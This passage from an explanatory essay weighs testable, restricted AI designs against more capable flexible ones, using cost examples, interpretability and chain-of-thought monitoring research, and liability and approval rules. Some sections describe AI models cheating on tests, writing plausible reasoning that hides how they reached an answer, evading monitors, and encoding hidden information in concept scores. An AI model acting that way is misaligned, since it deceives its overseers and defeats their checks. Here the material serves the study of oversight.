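A use of sparse models that takes fewer resources is to train one alongside an existing dense model, with connections that translate between the two models' internal values. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

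*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can explain single weights. This is harder than explaining a circuit picked out for one task, because the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. The study found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. It used only small models, including Gao and colleagues' coding model, so it does not show whether the method works at a larger scale.

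### Models that have to use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, then works out its answer from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might predict wing colour, beak shape and belly pattern before it names a species. A tester can compare each predicted concept with the photograph and correct any that are wrong. If changing "red wing" to "black wing" corrects the species, the error came from misidentifying the wing colour.

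Someone has to choose the concepts and label the training data with them. Labelling 10,000 photographs for 100 concepts takes a million labels. The model also loses any information that the concepts leave out, such as the bird's posture. Weng and colleagues' driving planner similarly lost information when it received only labelled boxes. How much a model loses depends on the task and the concepts.

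Concept names can also be misleading. If the model passes on a score of 0.83 for "red wing" instead of a yes, it may learn to encode other information in the exact value, such as the type of background. The tester would still see a sensible-looking concept. Passing on only yes or no prevents most of this, but it also discards the model's uncertainty about the wing.

### Reasoning written in words

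Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read it and check for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Developers did not have to redesign the network to make this possible. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations call this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity" for safety.

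*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a model's written reasoning on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model assigns both scores, and the researchers checked that it detected deliberate damage to the text. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems.

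OpenAI measured whether a monitor can work out from a model's reasoning what the model did or what influenced it, which is closer to the practical question. In late 2025 its researchers reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with easier monitoring, but this uses more computing in total. For example, a smaller model that needs a quarter of the computing per token but writes eight times as many tokens would use about twice as much computing for each answer.

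High scores for legibility and coverage do not prove that the model used the reasoning it wrote. Its internal calculations could settle on an answer early and then produce a plausible argument for it. A person could follow that argument to the same answer, so the text would still have full coverage. Gao and colleagues could switch off a circuit to check whether their model needed it. The nearest equivalent for written reasoning is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Emmons and colleagues say their scores should accompany, not replace, tests of whether a model can deliberately evade a monitor.

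Emmons and colleagues warn that changes in training or model design could also remove this advantage by making reasoning less readable. For example, a model might pass lists of numbers between its reasoning steps instead of words. If that made it faster or more capable, its developers would have to give up some of the improvement to keep the reasoning readable.

### What the property or the explanation leaves out

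A proof covers only the property that was specified. The 2026 competition added 50 checks of whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that increasing an input always moves the output in the expected direction. The networks failed all 50. The 139 earlier proofs are still correct, but they did not cover monotonicity. The people who set the new checks had not yet described them, so it is unclear how many of the failures would lead to bad advice in flight.

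Image proofs are narrower still. Each one covers an enormous number of images, but nearly all of them look identical to the original photograph, and none shows the same cat in fog or from behind. A certified accuracy of 66% is also measured on test photographs that people have already labelled correctly. For a new photograph, a verifier can prove that small changes will not affect the answer "cat", but it cannot prove that the answer is correct.

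Researchers choose this property partly because they can write it as a formula, which is much harder to do for "recognizes pedestrians" or "gives honest advice". Devanbu and colleagues called for work to define the properties that learned models should satisfy, as a necessary step towards verifying them. The collision-avoidance networks are an unusually favourable case because a few numbers describe each situation and aviation experts can state the right advice.

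The readable part of a model may also not be the part that matters. The four components in Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task involves only nine of them. The other 32 may affect what the model does in other situations. The researchers found circuits by starting from tasks they had thought of. This method could leave a harmful behaviour unexamined if nobody had written a task for it, even when every weight in the model is open to inspection.

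## When is testability worth the lost capability?

A testable design is worth choosing when the value it gives up is smaller than the losses that its better evidence lets us rule out. The most capable design is usually best when failures are easy to repair. But if one failure does a thousand times as much harm as a success does good, a testable design that gives up a tenth of the value can easily be the better choice.

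### Value minus the loss that tests cannot rule out

Let V be what a design earns on an average task, C the cost of one serious failure, and p the highest failure rate that the evidence leaves open. The net value of the design per task is

V − pC

Suppose a company wants an AI system to handle payments, and a serious failure costs 100,000. A flexible design earns 100 per task and has passed 10,000 test runs without a failure, so by the rule of three its failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. A more restricted design earns only 90, but its developers have shown that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. All these numbers are invented. The net values are

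Flexible: 100 − (0.0003 × 100,000) = 70

Testable: 90 − (0.00001 × 100,000) = 89

The company should choose the testable design, although it gives up 10% of the value. Several changes would reverse the choice.

| Change to the example | Flexible design | Testable design | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 89 | Testable |
| A failure costs 1,000,000 | −200 | 80 | Testable |
| A failure costs 10,000 | 97 | 89.9 | Flexible |
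| The flexible design passes 30,000 runs without a failure | 90 | 89 | Flexible |
| The testable design earns only 70 | 70 | 69 | Flexible |
| The flexible design earns 120 | 90 | 89 | Flexible |
| The testable design's bound is also 3 in 10,000 | 70 | 60 | Flexible |

With the other numbers fixed, the two designs break even when a failure costs about 34,500. They also break even when the testable design earns 71, so in this example the company could give up as much as 29% of the value.

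The last row describes a restriction that lowers performance without improving the evidence. An example could be a driving system that displays an object list its planner ignores. The testable design needs a practical way to demonstrate its lower failure-rate bound, because showing a rate of 1 in 100,000 on the whole system takes 300,000 runs without a failure. If the design had two safety channels that fail independently, each could be tested separately with about 950 failure-free runs.

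### Should a company use the bound or its best estimate?

After 10,000 clean runs, the flexible design's true failure rate may be far below the bound of 3 in 10,000. An analyst who began with no opinion about the rate would estimate it at about 1 in 10,000. If the testable design's bound came from 300,000 clean runs, the analyst would estimate its rate at about 1 in 300,000 by the same method. Using these estimates instead of the bounds, the flexible design nets 90.0 and the testable one 89.7, so the flexible design now comes out slightly ahead.

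A shop that refunds mistaken orders can reasonably use the estimates, because its gains and losses average out over many orders. If one failure could bankrupt the company or kill someone, the bound is the safer figure, because there may be no later tasks to make up for the loss.

Even then, multiplying a probability by a cost can hide the worst outcomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product to score an agent's safety, multiplying the chance that it breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, with a severity of 0.25 each time, has the same risk of 0.01 as one that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks with the maximum severity of 1. The paper therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and treats any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint. A company could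 similarly reject every design whose bound on irreversible harm is too high, then compare the net values of the rest.

### Why the cost may grow with ambition

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes it. In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Unlike hand-written rules, search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

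Some testable designs build in human knowledge, such as a fixed list of concepts or a hand-written driving planner. In Look's simulator tests, the best textbook planner beat UniAD's learned planner but scored below a newer learned system. In the payments example, the company should switch to the flexible design if it improves from 100 to 120 while the testable one stays at 90.

But more capable systems also tend to take on higher-stakes work. If the improved design handles payments where a failure costs 20% more, it nets 84 and the testable design nets 88.8. Sutton's argument is also about how a system finds its answers, which many restrictions don't affect. Recording a run, checking permissions or monitoring a car's stopping distance leaves the model free to learn in any way. Search and learning succeeded in chess and Go under strict limits. The programs had a fixed action space, since they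 could choose only legal moves, and the rules for who has won gave them a perfect test oracle, which most other work lacks.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that limits on action will also make AIs less useful. A tool AI only gives answers, which people check and carry out, while an agent AI acts for itself. The first problem with tools is that waiting for people slows them down. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes over a task and a person takes one minute to approve the result. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the task takes 1.9 minutes, and approval takes more than half of that. However fast the AI becomes, the total can't fall below one minute, so a company using it has more and more to gain by removing the person.

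The second problem is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiments to try. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that were not in their games. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that AI companies are already trying to build agents because their customers want them.

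This comparison leaves out the work of testing. An agent that can take every action a tool can, and many more, also has more ways to fail, and a tester has to rule them out. A restricted system also doesn't have to wait for a person. Baya acts on websites by itself within a fixed catalogue, and software can check each call in far less than a minute. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

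Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, raises a more basic difficulty. He spent six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, including instruments for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. Such engineers know exactly what each part should do. For example, a sensor might have to report a quantity every few milliseconds, with noise below a stated limit, across a stated temperature range.

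Byrnes then considers an AI that could found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a modern cloud computing business in 1994, because Amazon's staff and others had not yet invented it. Such an AI is valuable because nobody can say in advance what it should do each day. But a tester who cannot recognize a failure cannot put a bound on p in the decision rule.

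Byrnes says that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey even a specification that lists only what it must not do, such as break the law. The AI would also change its surroundings by inventing new technologies, so testing it in a safe environment would be like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track before driving it at high speed in freezing rain. He still considers reliability essential for such an AI. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but says that nobody yet knows how to write or test such a specification.

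### Could bounded services avoid the cost?

Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs a single AI with such a broad job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes building advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One of those tasks would be developing new services, so the collection could grow to cover everything a general agent could do. Developers could test each service separately and reuse the ones that worked well. They could also have independent systems compete to propose plans and find faults in them.

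Drexler gives the example of medical research, where people could use separate systems to design experiments, model cells, compare proposals and manage projects, instead of telling one agent to cure cancer. Regulators and ethics boards would keep their present roles. None of this requires a formal definition of human welfare. Translation systems likewise stay within their task even though, as Drexler notes, nobody has a formal specification of a good translation.

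Byrnes's company could work in the same way. One service would suggest new lines of business, others would look for flaws, people would choose, and further services would carry out parts of the plan within a budget. Testers could check whether a purchasing service stayed within its budget, but not whether the suggested business was a good idea, so the people who chose it would still have to judge that.

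Whether this makes the company slower depends on how quickly it has to decide. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions to AI, as in missile defence and financial trading. But companies and governments usually have time to consider a long-term strategy. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, so people can keep control without falling far behind.

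Gwern's essay gives a counterexample from chess. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people contributed mainly by choosing among moves that programs suggested. As the programs improved further, human mistakes increasingly decided who lost. People who choose between business plans they cannot evaluate might likewise add delay without adding safety. Drexler says that his approach sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality, but he supports this with arguments rather than measurements. Weng and colleagues found that, in driving at least, a narrow interface between modules could double a planner's error.

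Large language models complicate the proposal further, because one general model can now provide many services. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that were running or piloting agents and found that 17 used closed models. Ten teams named models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If a planning service and its critic run on the same model, they may share a blind spot that testing each alone would not reveal. Drexler recommends diverse systems partly to prevent this. He also accepts that interacting services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour, and that people could use the services to build dangerous agents.

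Engineering for testability may come to require less computation and labour. The slowdown from making output repeatable already varies from about 5% to several times the normal running time, depending on the method and workload, so choosing the right method can avoid most of it. In a 2026 essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI systems to write programs together with proofs that the programs work, which a simple checker can accept or reject. That would reduce the labour of building monitors, permission systems and catalogues of safe actions, though someone would still have to decide what to prove.

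### Do customers pay for reliability?

Pan and colleagues found that many companies already accept limits on their agents. Besides the interviews, they surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers said reliability was their greatest challenge, and Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately give up capability to keep agents controllable.

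Speed was often less important than quality. Two thirds of the developers who answered a question about response times could accept waits of minutes or longer, usually because the agent did background work that would take a person much more time. The four extra minutes that Baya takes to write and test its program would hardly matter for such work, but they would be a serious problem for a telephone assistant. Of the 20 teams, 5 needed answers in real time.

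The study ran from April to November 2025, and its participants probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. The ten-step limit may also reflect what models could do then, in which case companies would relax it as models improved. Some teams had a more lasting reason for caution, because they had built their prompts and tests around one model's behaviour. A newer model could break them, so these teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

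Waiting for a more capable model does not necessarily solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. One of their measures gives each task a consistency score of

(2s − 1)<sup>2</sup>

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose that one agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every task. Another always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%. They are equally accurate, but the first scores 0.64 for consistency and the second scores 1. The second is often more useful, because its users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

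Reliability can also save the cost of supervision. If the company in the payments example hired people to review the flexible design's work, and they caught every serious failure at a cost of 15 per task, that design would net 85. The testable design would still net more, at 89 without review. The flexible design with review would be better if the review cost less than 11 per task and still caught every serious failure.

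### Who pays and who benefits

The developer bears most of the burden of a testable design, though users may also get slower service or a system that handles a narrower range of tasks. The design benefits both users and people who never chose the product, such as pedestrians a car might otherwise hit or customers whose data an agent might otherwise leak. Other developers may also benefit, because they can copy a published method or reuse open test software without paying for the original work.

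A small company may have too few tasks to justify the fixed cost of testability. Suppose the testable payments system costs an extra 1,000,000 to build. Spread over five million tasks, this is 0.20 per task, far less than the system's advantage of 19. A start-up that expects only 50,000 tasks would pay 20 per task, so the flexible design would be the better choice. In *Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps*, a thesis based on literature reviews and interviews with AI companies, Indykov (2025) finds that improving one quality of a machine learning system usually affects others. Start-ups and smaller firms find such trade-offs hardest to manage, because they have fewer resources and less established ways of working.

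A company that does not bear the full cost of failures has a further reason to choose the flexible design. If it pays only a tenth of the damage, a failure costs it 10,000, and it nets 97 from the flexible design and 89.9 from the testable one. When the damage to others is counted too, the flexible design nets 70 and the testable one 89, so the design that earns the company more is worse overall.

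Competition makes it hard for one company to choose the testable design on its own. Customers notice that the flexible design earns them 100 per task and the testable one 90, but they can't easily see the difference in failure rates. If the flexible design fails 3 times in 10,000 tasks, about 97% of customers who each give it 100 tasks will never see a failure. A company that offers the testable design at the same price may lose these customers to a rival, although many of them would choose the testable design if they knew the risk. If every company had to meet the same testability standard, none would lose business to a rival by meeting it.

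### What liability, procurement and approval can change

Liability makes the developer pay for more of the damage. In the example, the testable design becomes more profitable once the company expects to pay more than about 34% of the cost of each failure. Liability works less well for rare and very large harms. A small company can't pay damages greater than its assets, and it may sell the flexible design for years before anything goes wrong. Injured people also have to show what caused the harm, which is easier if the system keeps a record of each run. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore keep fewer records unless the law requires them.

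Large customers can demand evidence before they buy. A bank might require a record of every payment an agent makes, and a person's approval of each one until the agent has completed 3,000 without an error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which developers use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements, and people review risky or hard-to-reverse actions more closely. Such rules give a testable design a commercial advantage, because its developer can collect convincing evidence sooner and the customer can stop paying for reviews. However, the evidence has to come from the same kinds of task, since a record of 3,000 small payments is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large one.

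Approval rules go further by keeping a product off the market until its developer supplies the evidence. Aviation is the best-documented example. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight-critical software to run deterministically and uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Every manufacturer that wants approval faces the same requirements, so a rival can't win orders by skipping them.

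The evidence required also increases with the harm a failure could do, much as the second term of the decision rule increases with C. Because Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network only advises the pilot, it faced relatively light requirements. The current rules bar learned components from the most critical functions.

That exclusion may also reduce capability, since a learned component might have performed better than the software it was not allowed to replace. Approval can also favour established companies that can afford the paperwork. The FAA at least knows clearly what an aircraft should do and what counts as a catastrophe. A regulator of Byrnes's company-running AI would have neither a full specification nor a comparable record of past failures. It could limit the money the AI may spend or the systems it may control, but every limit would also reduce what the AI could accomplish.
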